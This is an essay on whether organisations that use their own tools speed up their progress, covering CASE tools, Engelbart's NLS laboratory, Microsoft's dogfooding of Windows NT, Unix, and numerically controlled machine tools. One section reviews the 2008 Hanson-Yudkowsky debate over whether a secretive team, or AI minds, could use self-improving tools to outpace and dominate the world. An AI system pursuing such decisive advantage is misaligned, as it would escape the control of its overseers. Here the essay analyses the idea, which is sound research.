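Programmers had also been sceptical of compilers, but FORTRAN caught on within a year of its release. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools had been on sale for years when Jones found that they supported 27% of the workload. Courses for the two were similar in length, so course length doesn't explain the difference in adoption.

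A programmer could use FORTRAN without anyone else's cooperation, and it often saved time on the first task. An integrated CASE tool required a whole department to agree on a method, record its designs in one place and keep them up to date. Code generators were closer to FORTRAN in what they offered, so their small share of Jones's projects suggests that saving labour was not enough if a tool didn't work with a department's existing systems.

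There is also little sign that software companies were ahead of other firms in adopting CASE tools. Dun & Bradstreet, then one of the world's largest software suppliers, spent a year evaluating more than 100 CASE products and found none robust enough for building its future packages. *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)* (Banker and Kauffman, 1992) describes how First Boston, an investment bank, surveyed the market and began building its own integrated CASE tool in 1986. Developers at both firms had the technical skill to use such tools, and neither firm needed a regulator's permission or licensed staff. That made adoption possible, but a tool still had to do enough of the work to justify the disruption.

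## Engelbart's laboratory and the argument over tools that improve tools

The departments that bought CASE tools were using software that others had written. Two decades earlier, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, had his staff build their own computer tools for intellectual work, use them at once on that work, and rely on them to build better ones. He called this bootstrapping. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about why it hadn't helped his laboratory achieve more, in the same debate that produced the Intel thought experiment.

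### The plan of 1962

Engelbart set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He argued that people solve hard problems with the help of physical tools, language, working methods and training, and that engineers could redesign all four together. He thought the quickest gains would come from giving a person a computer with a screen and developing new ways of working to suit it.

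Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers and gave nine reasons. For example, programs have an exact form that a computer can process, and programmers already worked with computers. Programmers are also easier to judge than most other experts, because anyone can check whether a program works. The ninth reason was that the laboratory would have to write many programs itself, so better tools for programmers would speed up its own research. He called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan, and he thought the laboratory's staff were the natural first users of whatever they made.

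Engelbart proposed a team of four to six people whose job was to get better at whatever programming their research required. They would first build simple tools for writing and rearranging text, working quickly and roughly, since even a rough tool would help them build the next one. Later, a second group would turn the best results into systems for outsiders, again beginning with programmers.

Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he wanted only enough formal method to tell whether an improvement had occurred and which of two competing ideas was better. He expected the gains to be obvious without sophisticated measurement if the tools worked, and thought the team should become more scientific if nobody could see any after a year or so. He hoped for large gains, and in an imaginary demonstration in the report, a researcher estimates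 that three people with the tools are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without them.

### What the team built and how it used it

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, began funding the laboratory in 1963. Over the next five years the staff developed the oN-Line System (NLS), which Engelbart and English (1968) describe in detail in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*.

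One computer served 12 screens, ten of them normally in staff offices. Each screen had a keyboard, a mouse (which the laboratory had invented), and a small handset with five keys that the user pressed in combinations, like piano chords. With one hand on the mouse and the other on the handset, a user could type D and W for "delete word", point at the word and confirm. People needed about five hours of practice before the handset was worth using.

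NLS stored text as an outline of numbered statements, with links from one statement to another. A user could display only the main headings, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements in which "memory" appeared within four words of "allocation". These features worked for programs as well as reports, so a programmer could view the main steps of a program and then open the details of one.

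The staff aimed to do all their work this way, including plans, programs, memos and much of their communication with each other. They had already used an earlier version of the tools to produce an annual report, *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967). Later they added the Journal, a permanent archive of memos and messages, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years (Bardini and Friedewald, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, 2002).

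Engelbart's staff also used NLS to build NLS. One of their programs, Tree Meta, could produce a translator for a new programming language from a written description of that language. They used it to make a translator for a language that described NLS commands. To change how a command worked, a programmer could often just edit its description on the screen, and the translator would turn the edited description into a new version of the system. Engelbart and English say that writing, compiling and debugging on screen greatly reduced the effort of adding new functions, but they give no figures.

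On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (1978), he recalls controlling the system from the podium in front of an 18-foot screen, while two leased television links connected him to colleagues in Menlo Park who worked with him on the same display.

Engelbart's laboratory is a clearer example of early self-adoption than any of the earlier cases. The staff used each version of their system as soon as it ran, while outside organisations could not subscribe to a regular service until 1974.

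### How the laboratory came apart

The laboratory was well funded at first. *Computer-Augmented Management-System Research and Development of Augmentation Facility*, a 1970 report on one of its contracts, gives the contract's value as $1,515,222 over two years. The staff had grown to about 30 by 1969 and later reached 50, according to the Computer History Museum.

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre for ARPANET, ARPA's planned computer network. He hoped its users would adopt NLS, but most of them wanted a library service, and simpler mail programs met their need for messages. Bardini and Friedewald quote memos by Richard Watson, who worked at the laboratory. In January 1972 he reported that people at other sites considered it "somewhat of a joke". In 1973 he wrote that the staff had often seen the network's needs in terms of what NLS could do, and had sometimes failed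 to meet the actual needs.

Several people who had built NLS, including Bill English, left in 1970 and 1971 for the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the copier company Xerox had just founded. In 1972 Engelbart put the remaining staff into discussion groups with compulsory weekly meetings of at least two hours. Members complained about unclear roles and goals, and about Engelbart going off alone to develop ideas. He then offered to pay half the fee for anyone who wanted to attend a fashionable self-improvement seminar, which made the conflicts worse.

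Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974, while Engelbart writes of twelve years of continuous support from 1963, which would put the end at about 1975. SRI sold the system in 1977 to Tymshare, a computer services company, which renamed it Augment. It faded away in the 1980s under another owner.

The ideas did much better than the laboratory. PARC kept the mouse, dropped the five-key handset and designed its systems to be easy for beginners. Former members of the team also took their work to Apple, Adobe and Sun Microsystems. Historians often treat NLS as a forerunner of the World Wide Web's linked documents.

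The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, says bootstrapping helped his laboratory produce more innovations than probably any other computer laboratory. It blames the laboratory's loss of funding on rival approaches, such as artificial intelligence and personal computers. The list of inventions is impressive, but a talented team with good ideas could have produced it without bootstrapping. Crediting bootstrapping would require evidence that the earlier inventions made the later ones easier.

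### Hanson's UberTool

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the three short posts from November 2008 in which Hanson made his case. He first defined one type of tool as "aiding" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Tools can form a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and each link is strong, the tools may all improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought that such bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

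Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, asking a venture capitalist for money. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

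The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood before almost anyone else that computer tools were unusually useful for improving other computer tools. He knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never expected to take over the world. But if a head start in a powerful technology were enough to outpace everyone else, his team should have had a decent chance of doing so.

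In the third post, *Friendly Teams*, Hanson pointed out that Engelbart's laboratory had displaced hardly anything. Its tools "did not seem to have enabled them to be radically productive", even at improving the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed with a plan that looks so unlikely to work for UberTool.

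The history of the mouse fits this explanation. Engelbart's team had the big insight, and people at other companies spent years making it something anyone could use. Watson's memos also fit, since they describe a laboratory that was learning little from its outside users. But unlike UberTool, Engelbart published his methods, showed them to a thousand competitors and colleagues, and wanted outsiders to use the system, so his failure is weak evidence about what secrecy might have achieved.

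### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on 26 November in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He accepted that the tools had made people more productive, but argued that they had done little to help people produce further improvements.

He took writing as an example. Suppose Engelbart expected text editing on a screen to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. The rest of their effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, and cutting and pasting doesn't help much with those. Designing a better computer system is similar, because most of the hard work is thinking.

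A small laboratory also gets most of its technology from outside. Engelbart's team bought its main computer from a manufacturer. Yudkowsky calculated that if a laboratory creates 1% of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

Finally, the gains shrink with each round. In another of his examples, a tool raises productivity by 50%, which leads to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%. Together these make the laboratory about 67% more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67), with little improvement after that, which isn't enough to keep ahead of a world with a thousand times as many engineers.

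Hanson had already challenged the idea that the gains were so small. In a comment on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Recursion, Magic*, he asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the gain was not the main issue, because office software might give a one-time boost, like a compiler that compiles itself.

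### Two savers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explained the difference with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend is persuaded to try investing, buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and says he is now taking advantage of recursion. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. Yudkowsky wanted him to keep putting the payments, or "coupons", into more bonds.

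Suppose that two savers each buy a $10,000 bond that pays 5% a year. One puts every coupon in a drawer, and the other uses every coupon to buy more bonds at the same rate. If *y* is a saver's total after *t* years, then:

- **One bond:** The total grows by the same amount each year, so d*y*/d*t* = 500 and *y* = 10,000 + 500*t*.
- **Reinvested coupons:** The total grows in proportion to its size. With one coupon a year, *y* = 10,000 × 1.05^*t*. The continuous version is d*y*/d*t* = *Ay*, which gives *y* = 10,000 × e^(*At*), where *A* is the rate of return.

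| | Interest in year 1 | Total after 10 years | Interest in year 11 | Total after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | $500 | $15,000 | $500 | $35,000 |
| Reinvested coupons | $500 | $16,289 | $814 | $114,674 |

The first saver has a one-off gain and the second has sustained feedback. Their totals differ by only 9% after ten years, although the gap eventually becomes large. ARPA supported Engelbart's laboratory for about that long, so even a complete list of what it built might not show which saver it resembled. The interest each saver earns in year 11 distinguishes them better than their totals do. The equivalent for a laboratory would be to compare how long improvements of similar difficulty took at the beginning and end of the decade.

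Yudkowsky suggested another way to tell the savers apart: give each of them $10,000. The first would put it in the drawer and earn no more than before, while the second would earn more every year from then on. In between is someone who reinvests 0.1% of all earnings, a sustained loop but one so weak that it takes a very long time to matter. In the comments, Yudkowsky placed Engelbart near this weak end. The laboratory's tools were like low-coupon bonds whose interest didn't buy many more bonds.

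Hanson objected that a feedback loop doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate. The example of the savers supports his point, since the wealth of the one who reinvests everything grows by a constant 5% a year, exactly at Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. This saver would need a higher rate of return than other people get to pull away from them, and a rate that rises with wealth for growth to accelerate.

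### Other reasons for the failure

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that the tools had not made the team dramatically better at improving them. They were probably right, but they inferred this from what became of the laboratory, since neither had measurements of its productivity. Engelbart had decided against elaborate measurement at the start. His report to NASA on how the staff used the system, *Advanced intellect-augmentation techniques*, offered a "subjective impression" of working with it. An IBM study for the Air Force concluded that NLS could improve productivity in programming, but this was an opinion rather than a measured gain.

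The most telling evidence is a November 1973 memo by Donald Wallace, a staff member. Wallace acknowledged some progress but wrote that most people thought a breakthrough in programming was "necessary and maybe long overdue". Engelbart had chosen to improve programming first and had expected gains within about a year. Wallace also suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that Engelbart was deliberately creating chaos to bring about the breakthrough, so the memo shouldn't be given too much weight.

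Even if the tools did disappoint, one laboratory is one observation, and several ordinary problems could have produced the same result:

- **Funding:** The money ran out in the mid-1970s, which is too late to explain why progress hadn't taken off by 1970.
- **Learning:** NLS took practice, and new readers usually disliked its numbered text. This helps explain why outsiders ignored it, much as many developers ignored CASE tools. It is a poor explanation for slow progress inside the laboratory, where the staff had already learned the system.
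- **Commercial sense:** Engelbart's team built what interested it and was slow to find out what other people wanted. Better salesmanship could have brought in money and more users, and with them some of Hanson's small insights, but it would not have made the existing staff much faster.
- **Loss of staff:** The system with 12 screens was only just coming into use at the end of 1968, and its builders began leaving in 1970. The full system and the original team therefore had only about two years together.

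The last of these is the best defence of bootstrapping, because it means the loop may have had too little time to work. But the staff had been using earlier versions for years, and people who were rapidly getting more productive every month would have had good reason to stay.

### If the tools did most of the work

People using NLS did nearly all the thinking themselves. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations have different implications for a producer whose tools do much of its work.

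If Hanson is right, such a producer would still need a steady supply of small insights. Keeping its best tools to itself would cut it off from what customers discover by using them, and a rival that sold similar tools widely might improve faster. The producer could avoid this problem only if it could use its tools to generate those insights. That would probably work for faults that show up in its own work, but the needs of a hospital or a bank would be harder to anticipate.

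If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, the outcome depends on how much of the work the tools do. By Amdahl's law, tools that do a share *s* of the work can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). That limit is about 1.02 for a share of 2%, 2 for 50%, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. Engelbart's results would therefore be little guide to a producer at the upper end of this range. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a different story" if UberTool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual labour.

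But even a 90% share gives only a one-off gain if it stays at 90%. For the feedback to continue, each generation of tools would have to take over some of the remaining work, or get better at the thinking that leads to the next generation. The producer would also have to make most of the progress it uses. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, a company that makes half of that progress itself gets only half the benefit of its faster staff.

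## Dogfooding at Microsoft and other technology firms

Engelbart's staff used their own system because they hoped it would make them better at research. Software companies later took up the habit for more modest reasons, mainly to find bugs but also to show confidence in their products. Dogfooding, as the practice is called, is a firm's use of its own product in daily work, often before release. The word comes from Microsoft, where a manager had to push for the practice because so few people were using the product.

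In the late 1980s Paul Maritz ran the LAN Manager project, Microsoft's software for networking office computers. Novell dominated that market. In a podcast interview summarised by GeekWire, Maritz recalled that LAN Manager had no customers, so he emailed his team that they would have to use it themselves. Popik's *Eat your own dog food* quotes a Wikipedia entry that dates the email to 1988 and describes it as a challenge to the test manager, Brian Valentine, to increase use of the product inside Microsoft. Valentine named an internal server "dogfood". The phrase came from a sales manager, Jim Harris, who liked to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food.

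Microsoft's engineers knew LAN Manager better than any customer could, but that hadn't led the company to use it widely. GeekWire partly credits dogfooding for Microsoft's later victory over Novell but gives no evidence of how much it contributed.

### Building Windows NT with Windows NT

Dave Cutler's team began work on Windows NT, a new operating system, in November 1988. Cutler and most of the first members came from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. The team couldn't use NT at first, so it did most of the early development on OS/2, an older operating system, with a program that simulated a chip Intel hadn't finished, according to Lucovsky's *Windows A Software Engineering Odyssey*.

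Cutler ordered the team to switch to NT once it was usable, according to jmmv.dev's *Windows NT peeking into the cradle* (2023), a review of a book about the project. The build lab, where a few engineers combined everyone's code into a complete system, switched in March 1991. From then on, as *Programming Windows* puts it, "Microsoft was using NT to build NT". Customers couldn't buy the first version, NT 3.1, until July 1993.

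In *SuperSite Flashback*, Thurrott (2013) interviewed David Thompson, who had run the networking team for Windows NT. Microsoft's email program didn't yet work on NT, so Thompson rewrote it to let his colleagues stop using their other systems. His team also prepared NT to run the server that stored NT's own source code. The file system was still a prototype, and a failure on that server would have been a disaster for the project.

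The build lab produced a new version of NT almost every day. It collected the developers' changes in the morning and spent about five hours turning them into a working system, usually fixing one or two errors by hand. If the system started up, the lab released it, and at four in the afternoon about 100 machines began running stress tests. Developers also installed the new version on their own computers. In the early days Lucovsky walked around the building and wrote down what had gone wrong.

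"When you are forced to use the system yourself, you see bugs," Thompson said. He would then find the person responsible. A developer who might have ignored a stranger's bug report had to face a colleague who couldn't work.

Larry Osterman, another NT developer, recalls in Microsoft's *It's on the whiteboard* that having to wear goat horns had no effect on him because "I have no shame". As the team grew, it sometimes went days without a good build. Cutler eventually moved into the build lab and made people explain their mistakes to him in person, which Osterman found far more effective.

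### What it cost, and what it saved

A faulty change could hold up everyone who was waiting for the next build. Lucovsky estimated how much repair time this caused as the team grew:

| Version | Developers | Testers | Faulty changes per day | Repair time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT 3.1 (1993) | 200 | 140 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| NT 3.5 (1994) | 300 | 230 | 1.6 | 41 minutes |
| NT 3.51 (1995) | 450 | 325 | 2.5 | 1.2 hours |
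| NT 4.0 (1996) | 800 | 700 | 6.6 | 3.8 hours |
| Windows 2000 (1999) | 1,400 | 1,700 | 15.3 | 10.2 hours |

For Windows 2000, he assumed that each of the 1,400 developers made four such mistakes a year and that each mistake took 40 minutes to fix. That gives 1,400 × 4 / 365 ≈ 15.3 mistakes a day, or about 10 hours of repairs, which is longer than a normal working day. These figures are rules of thumb, not measurements. Most of the delay came from so many people sharing one copy of the code, so a large team would have had much of this trouble even without dogfooding.

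Dogfooding made the developers' own machines crash more often, and Microsoft's engineers don't say how many hours they lost to this. In Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2011), Windows developer Raymond Chen writes that the Windows division ran unfinished versions of both Windows and Exchange, Microsoft's email server. When one exposed a bug in the other, the whole division could be without email until somebody found the cause. Chen thought the outages were worth it because customers would otherwise have found the bug.

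There is little sign that running NT reduced the labour of writing the next version. *How Many Lines of Code in Windows?* (2005) reproduces figures from a book by Vincent Maraia. Between 1993 and 2003 the number of developers rose from 200 to 2,000, and the code grew from 4–5 million lines to 50 million. The code per developer rose from about 22,500 lines to 25,000. The totals include earlier teams' code, so they aren't a measure of productivity, but they don't suggest that Microsoft needed fewer people. Dogfooding didn't replace paid testers either, since their number grew even faster than the number of developers.

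Better computers did not make Windows builds quicker. Lucovsky told Thurrott that every version took about 12 hours to build, while his slides list 5 hours for NT 3.1 and 8 hours for Windows 2000 on a much more powerful machine. Whichever figures are right, Windows grew enough to offset the faster hardware.

The clearest time saving came from a different tool, a new source control system that the team chose in 1999 to store the code and track everyone's changes. Updating a developer's copy of the code went from taking two hours a day to five minutes, and groups could work separately without holding one another up. Microsoft had developed the system from technology it acquired elsewhere. Joel on Software's *And You Thought You Had Source Control Problems* (2001) points out that the Windows team didn't use SourceSafe, the source control product that Microsoft sold.

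### Staff who preferred other products

Digital, where Cutler had worked before Microsoft, sold its own version of Unix. Jon "maddog" Hall, who worked there, recalls in *Eating Your Own Dogfood* (2010) that its managers had Microsoft Windows on their desks and often used VMS, another Digital system, for serious editing. One senior manager admitted to hating Unix and stayed for the money. The engineers released a complex new file system to customers without having used it on any of the machines they depended on. When Hall asked why, they replied, "What if the file system lost data?" Thompson's team had taken that risk with NT. Hall campaigned for dogfooding, so he probably remembered the worst examples.

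Apple also had to order its staff to use its own computers. In the company memo *No More Typewriters*, Scott (1980) banned typewriter purchases with immediate effect and set a goal of having no typewriters left by the start of 1981. He wanted Apple to "prove it inside before we try and convince our customers". Anyone who gave up a typewriter for an Apple II would get priority for the company's newer machines. He also told a colleague to get rid of a word processor made by Digital. Typing isn't the core work of a computer maker, so even if everyone had complied, Apple would have learned little about whether its computers could help design computers.

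Yahoo had little success persuading its staff to use Yahoo Mail. In 2013 executives reminded them to switch from Microsoft's Outlook, and Fox News' *Even Yahoo employees don't use Yahoo Mail* reports that only 25% had done so. The executives called the switch "a matter of principle" in their memo, which digi.no published. Staff may have had a practical reason not to switch, because according to HuffPost they apparently couldn't get their work email in Yahoo's phone app.

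The best-documented case is Hotmail, a web email service that Microsoft bought at the end of 1997. Its web servers ran FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, and machines running Solaris, a commercial version of Unix, stored its users' data. Microsoft moved the web servers to Windows 2000 in June and July 2000. *Converting a UNIX .COM Site to Windows*, an internal paper that later leaked, lists the company's reasons, including better use of the hardware and the principle that a Microsoft property "should eat its own dogfood". The Register's *MS paper touts Unix in Hotmail's Win2k switch* names the paper's author as David Brooks, of the Windows 2000 server group.

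Brooks reported that Windows handled more traffic than FreeBSD, but he also acknowledged its faults. A small staff had to manage Hotmail's more than 3,000 identical web servers by script, yet many Windows functions worked only through menus and dialog boxes. The smallest copy of Windows the team could safely make took up 900 megabytes, compared with a few tens of megabytes for FreeBSD, and its size slowed installation. Nobody on the project had worked out whether the benefits would justify the licence costs for an ordinary customer.

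In December 2001 a Microsoft spokesperson admitted that the move was still unfinished, according to The Register's *Microsoft Hotmail still runs on U**x* (2001). The Register thought FreeBSD was still running behind the scenes, but some or all of what remained may have been Solaris, which Brooks says the data servers used.

But even before anyone considered moving Hotmail to Windows, its programmers wrote and debugged its code on Windows NT in Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers, and then converted the finished code to run on Unix. Brooks thought Visual Studio was far better than any Unix tool. Hotmail's staff seem to have judged Microsoft's products much as any other customer would have.

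These examples probably exaggerate how reluctant employees are, because a company whose staff happily use its products has no need to send them memos about it. They do show that a product has to be good at the employees' work before they will use it willingly, even if they know it well and get it free.

### Unix, a tool its makers wanted

Unix met that condition from the beginning. The Bell Labs programmers who created it wanted a pleasant place to program, and nobody had to tell them to use it. AI companies that write code with their own models are in a position closer to that of the Unix programmers than to that of the LAN Manager team.

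In 1969 Bell Labs was pulling out of Multics, a large shared computer system that had run late. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues were about to lose the convenient computer access the project had given them. Their managers wouldn't buy them a large machine, so Thompson found a little-used PDP-7, a small computer made by Digital. *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* (Ritchie, 1980) describes how they first wrote each program on another computer, which punched it onto paper tape, and then carried the tape to the PDP-7. Thompson gradually wrote a file system, an editor and an assembler, which turns assembly language into machine instructions. After that they could write Unix on Unix, without paper tape. In 1970 they used the PDP-7 to prepare a version for a newer computer, the PDP-11, whose disk hadn't arrived yet.

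Ritchie and Thompson explain in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, as the NT team did, that this mattered because designers who have to use their own system soon notice its faults and want to correct them. But Unix also took over part of its makers' work of writing software, which LAN Manager could not do.

Pipes, which the group added in 1972, are a simple example. A pipe passes one program's output directly to another. To sort a list, divide it into pages and print it, someone could type `sort input | pr | opr`, which combined three existing programs.

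A program called yacc saved more specialised work. It takes the grammar of a programming language and produces the part of a compiler that recognises the language's statements. According to McIlroy's *A Research UNIX Reader*, Stephen Johnson used yacc to build a new compiler for C, the language in which the group had by then rewritten Unix. Johnson and Ritchie then used the compiler to move Unix to a different make of computer. McIlroy, who worked in the group, remembered times when advances "built upon and reinforced one another".

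Unix provides better evidence of feedback than anything from Windows NT, but nobody measured how strong the feedback was. In the foreword to a journal issue on Unix, McIlroy, Pinson and Tague (1978) say that the first system had taken only about five person-years when Bell Labs began using it for telephone projects. They argue that good tools could shrink big jobs to a manageable size. IBM's OS/360 had taken about a thousand times as much work, partly because it was a far larger product. McIlroy and colleagues acknowledge that early Unix lacked much of what a commercial system offered.

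Acceleration is also hard to find. The group published seven editions of its manual between 1971 and 1979, but only two more by 1986. McIlroy explains that the system had matured, other departments had taken over distribution, and the manual had become difficult to organise. The dates therefore don't prove that research slowed down, but they don't suggest that each edition made the next one quicker to produce either. The number of people working on Unix kept growing, both in the original group and in the departments that supported it.

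### When the makers are unlike the customers

Even a colleague can use a product differently from the person who wrote it. In *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* on Joel on Software, Joel Spolsky, who ran a small software company, describes how using his own product led him to automate the tedious job of importing web pages, cutting it from a day to half a minute. A colleague who tried the automated import on other websites found about 10 bugs that Spolsky had missed.

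Customers differ from the makers much more than that. The first reviewers of Windows NT called it "too big, too slow", although its developers had been using it for over two years. Cutler had put stability ahead of speed, so the criticism wasn't a complete surprise. But the developers had also started out with top-of-the-range PCs that Lucovsky called "ungodly expensive", and a slow system is easier to tolerate on a fast computer. Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, kept asking about performance because most likely buyers couldn't afford such machines. For NT 3.5, the team made it a priority to reduce the system's size and improve its speed.

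Employees' computers and networks also differ from those of many customers. Many of NT's potential customers had networks that ran on Novell's software, and Thompson thought Microsoft couldn't have sold NT for office desktops without a program to connect to them. His team wrote one, but Microsoft was unlikely to discover the need through dogfooding because it had ordered its staff to use its own network software. Theimer (2001) explains in *Software Development at Microsoft* that the company first tried a nearly finished product on employees outside the project. It then sent the product to outside volunteers, because a system like Windows 2000 needed hundreds of thousands of them to cover even a fraction of the possible combinations of hardware and software.

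Unix suited its makers so well that outsiders found it hard to learn. Ritchie (1977) admitted in *The UNIX Time-sharing System* that its commands were "terse to the point of being cryptic", and for the first two years newcomers had to sit beside its programmers to learn it. The group found its first outside users partly because it needed money. To get about $65,000 for the PDP-11, it had promised Bell Labs a system for editing and formatting text, and in 1971 it offered this to the patent department. Patent applications needed numbered lines, which a competing commercial system couldn't print, so the programmers quickly added them. For the rest of that year, three typists worked on patent applications all day while the programmers tried to keep working on the same small machine, where testing a new program could crash the system for everyone. The patent department adopted Unix, and by 1978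 more than 300 Unix systems were running in AT&T's telephone companies and laboratories.

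## Machine tools and telephone exchanges

The cases so far all come from computing, but machine tool builders and telephone companies could also automate their own core work with equipment they made. Much of the evidence about them comes from official statistics and economists, whereas the evidence on computing came mainly from the people who built the tools.

A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe or a press. Manufacturers use them to make parts for cars, aircraft and other machines. *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of robotic arms that help assemble chips. Machine tools also make parts for new machine tools, so a builder with a better lathe could in principle use it to make the next one more cheaply.

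### Cutting metal from coded instructions

On an ordinary milling machine, a skilled machinist moves the metal and the cutter by hand and keeps checking the measurements. Numerical control (NC) replaces the machinist's hand movements with coded instructions. Duke and Brand (1981), in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*, describe how it worked at the time:

1. A programmer works out the movements for a part and punches them onto a tape.
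2. A control unit reads the tape and turns the code into signals.
3. The signals drive the tool to the right position on the metal.
4. A feedback mechanism corrects the movement, or stops it, if it strays too far from the instructions.

With numerical control (NC), the shop no longer needed templates or guides for each part, and one operator could look after several machines. NC also led to the machining centre, which drills, mills and bores. It changes its own cutting tools in a few seconds, a job that used to take an operator several minutes.

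The idea came from John Parsons, whose company made helicopter rotor blades and needed accurate templates to check their curved shape. According to the American Precision Museum's *John T. Parsons*, he and Frank Stulen used an IBM machine in 1947 to calculate a series of positions along the curve, then set each position by hand on a boring mill. When Parsons heard that Lockheed was planning an aircraft with parts hollowed out to save weight, he persuaded the US Air Force that a machine could cut such shapes automatically.

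The Air Force had good reason to listen. Jet engines had made combat aircraft faster, which put more stress on their structure. East Tennessee State University's *Numerical Control Programming* explains that the parts therefore needed more complicated shapes, which cost more to machine.

Parsons's company signed an Air Force contract in 1949, with IBM, the Snyder Corporation and MIT as subcontractors, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *John T. Parsons*. The Space Studies Institute's *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976) dates the Air Force contract to 1948 and MIT's share of the work to 1949. MIT became the main contractor in 1951, demonstrated a converted Cincinnati milling machine in 1952, and offered its results free to interested companies in 1953.

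Machine tool builders followed, also with Air Force support. Giddings & Lewis won a contract in 1954 to develop a commercial control system. In 1956 Cincinnati Milacron bought the US licence to another company's controls and fitted them to machines for an Air Force programme, according to American Machinist's *Gaining control over machine tools*.

A maker of aircraft parts had the idea for numerical control, and a military customer paid for it. This fits the economist Eric von Hippel's finding, described on BBVA OpenMind, that users often invent production equipment. Aircraft makers were also the first large users, because they needed shapes that were hard to cut by hand and the government would pay for the equipment. In 1973 the US Defense Department owned $300 million worth of numerically controlled equipment, according to the GAO, the government's auditor.

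### How much of it the builders used

Duke and Brand date the first use of NC in making machine tools to the mid-1950s, only a few years after MIT's demonstration. But NC spread slowly in the builders' own plants. About 20 years later, a trade inventory from 1976–78 found it on nearly 4% of their machines, compared with 2% in all metalworking industries, the builders' customers.

Even that small lead is uncertain. *Competitive Assessment of the U.S. Metalworking Machine Tool Industry* (West, Fravel and colleagues, 1983), written for the US International Trade Commission, cites a 1978 Army study that also found 4%. It uses the study as evidence about machine tool builders, but describes the sample as covering all manufacturing companies with at least 20 production workers. If that description is right, the builders were not ahead of other manufacturers of that size.

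The Commission also sent questionnaires to 200 machine tool producers. The 140 that replied had these machines in use at the end of 1982:

| Age of machine | All machines | With NC | Share with NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 years | 1,764 | 660 | 37% |
| 5–9 years | 1,970 | 442 | 22% |
| 10–19 years | 4,569 | 518 | 11% |
| 20 years or more | 8,772 | 66 | 1% |
| Total | 17,075 | 1,686 | 10% |

When machine tool builders bought new machines, they chose numerically controlled (NC) ones about as often as everyone else. The National Research Council's *The U.S. Machine Tool Industry and the Defense Industrial Base* (1983) puts NC at 36% of all machine tools bought in the United States in 1982. The builders had few NC machines overall because they bought so few new machines of any kind, and more than half of the machines they owned were at least 20 years old.

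NC's share of machines understates its share of the work, because an NC machine usually did more than an ordinary one. If each did as much cutting as three ordinary machines, the 10% would have done a quarter of the total, still a modest share 30 years after the first demonstration.

### Why the American builders were slow

Duke and Brand blame the slow spread of new technology on the industry's many small firms, which made complicated products in small batches. A car factory can spread the cost of a special machine over a huge number of identical parts, but a lathe builder can't. That is a good reason to avoid mass-production equipment, but not to avoid numerical control (NC), which the GAO said was particularly useful for small batches.

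Lack of money is a better explanation. Orders for new machine tools could rise 75% in one year and fall 50% in another. Builders saved profits from good years to keep skilled workers through bad ones, and few banks wanted to lend to small firms with such unstable sales. In 1977, companies that made metal-cutting tools spent about half as much per employee on plant and equipment as the average American manufacturer.

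The builders' attitudes probably mattered too. The National Research Council concluded that the traditional firms placed little value on having the latest technology in their own plants. Its committee included several industry executives, so the criticism came partly from within the industry.

Some builders also had little use for what they made. About a quarter of the industry's employees worked for firms that made metal-forming tools, such as presses. But these firms, like the rest of the industry, mostly needed cutting tools to make their products, so building better presses did little to improve their own production. Between 1958 and 1980, output per hour rose by 1.5% a year at firms that made cutting tools and by only 0.1% at those that made forming tools. The gap may have had other causes, but a firm can't make its own production much more efficient by improving a product it doesn't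 use.

These figures show no sign of accelerating progress. Output per hour across the industry rose 1.1% a year, compared with 2.8% for all manufacturing, and it was lower in 1980 than in 1966. Firms kept skilled staff on when there was little work, which made productivity look worse in slow years, but 1980 was not an especially slow year.

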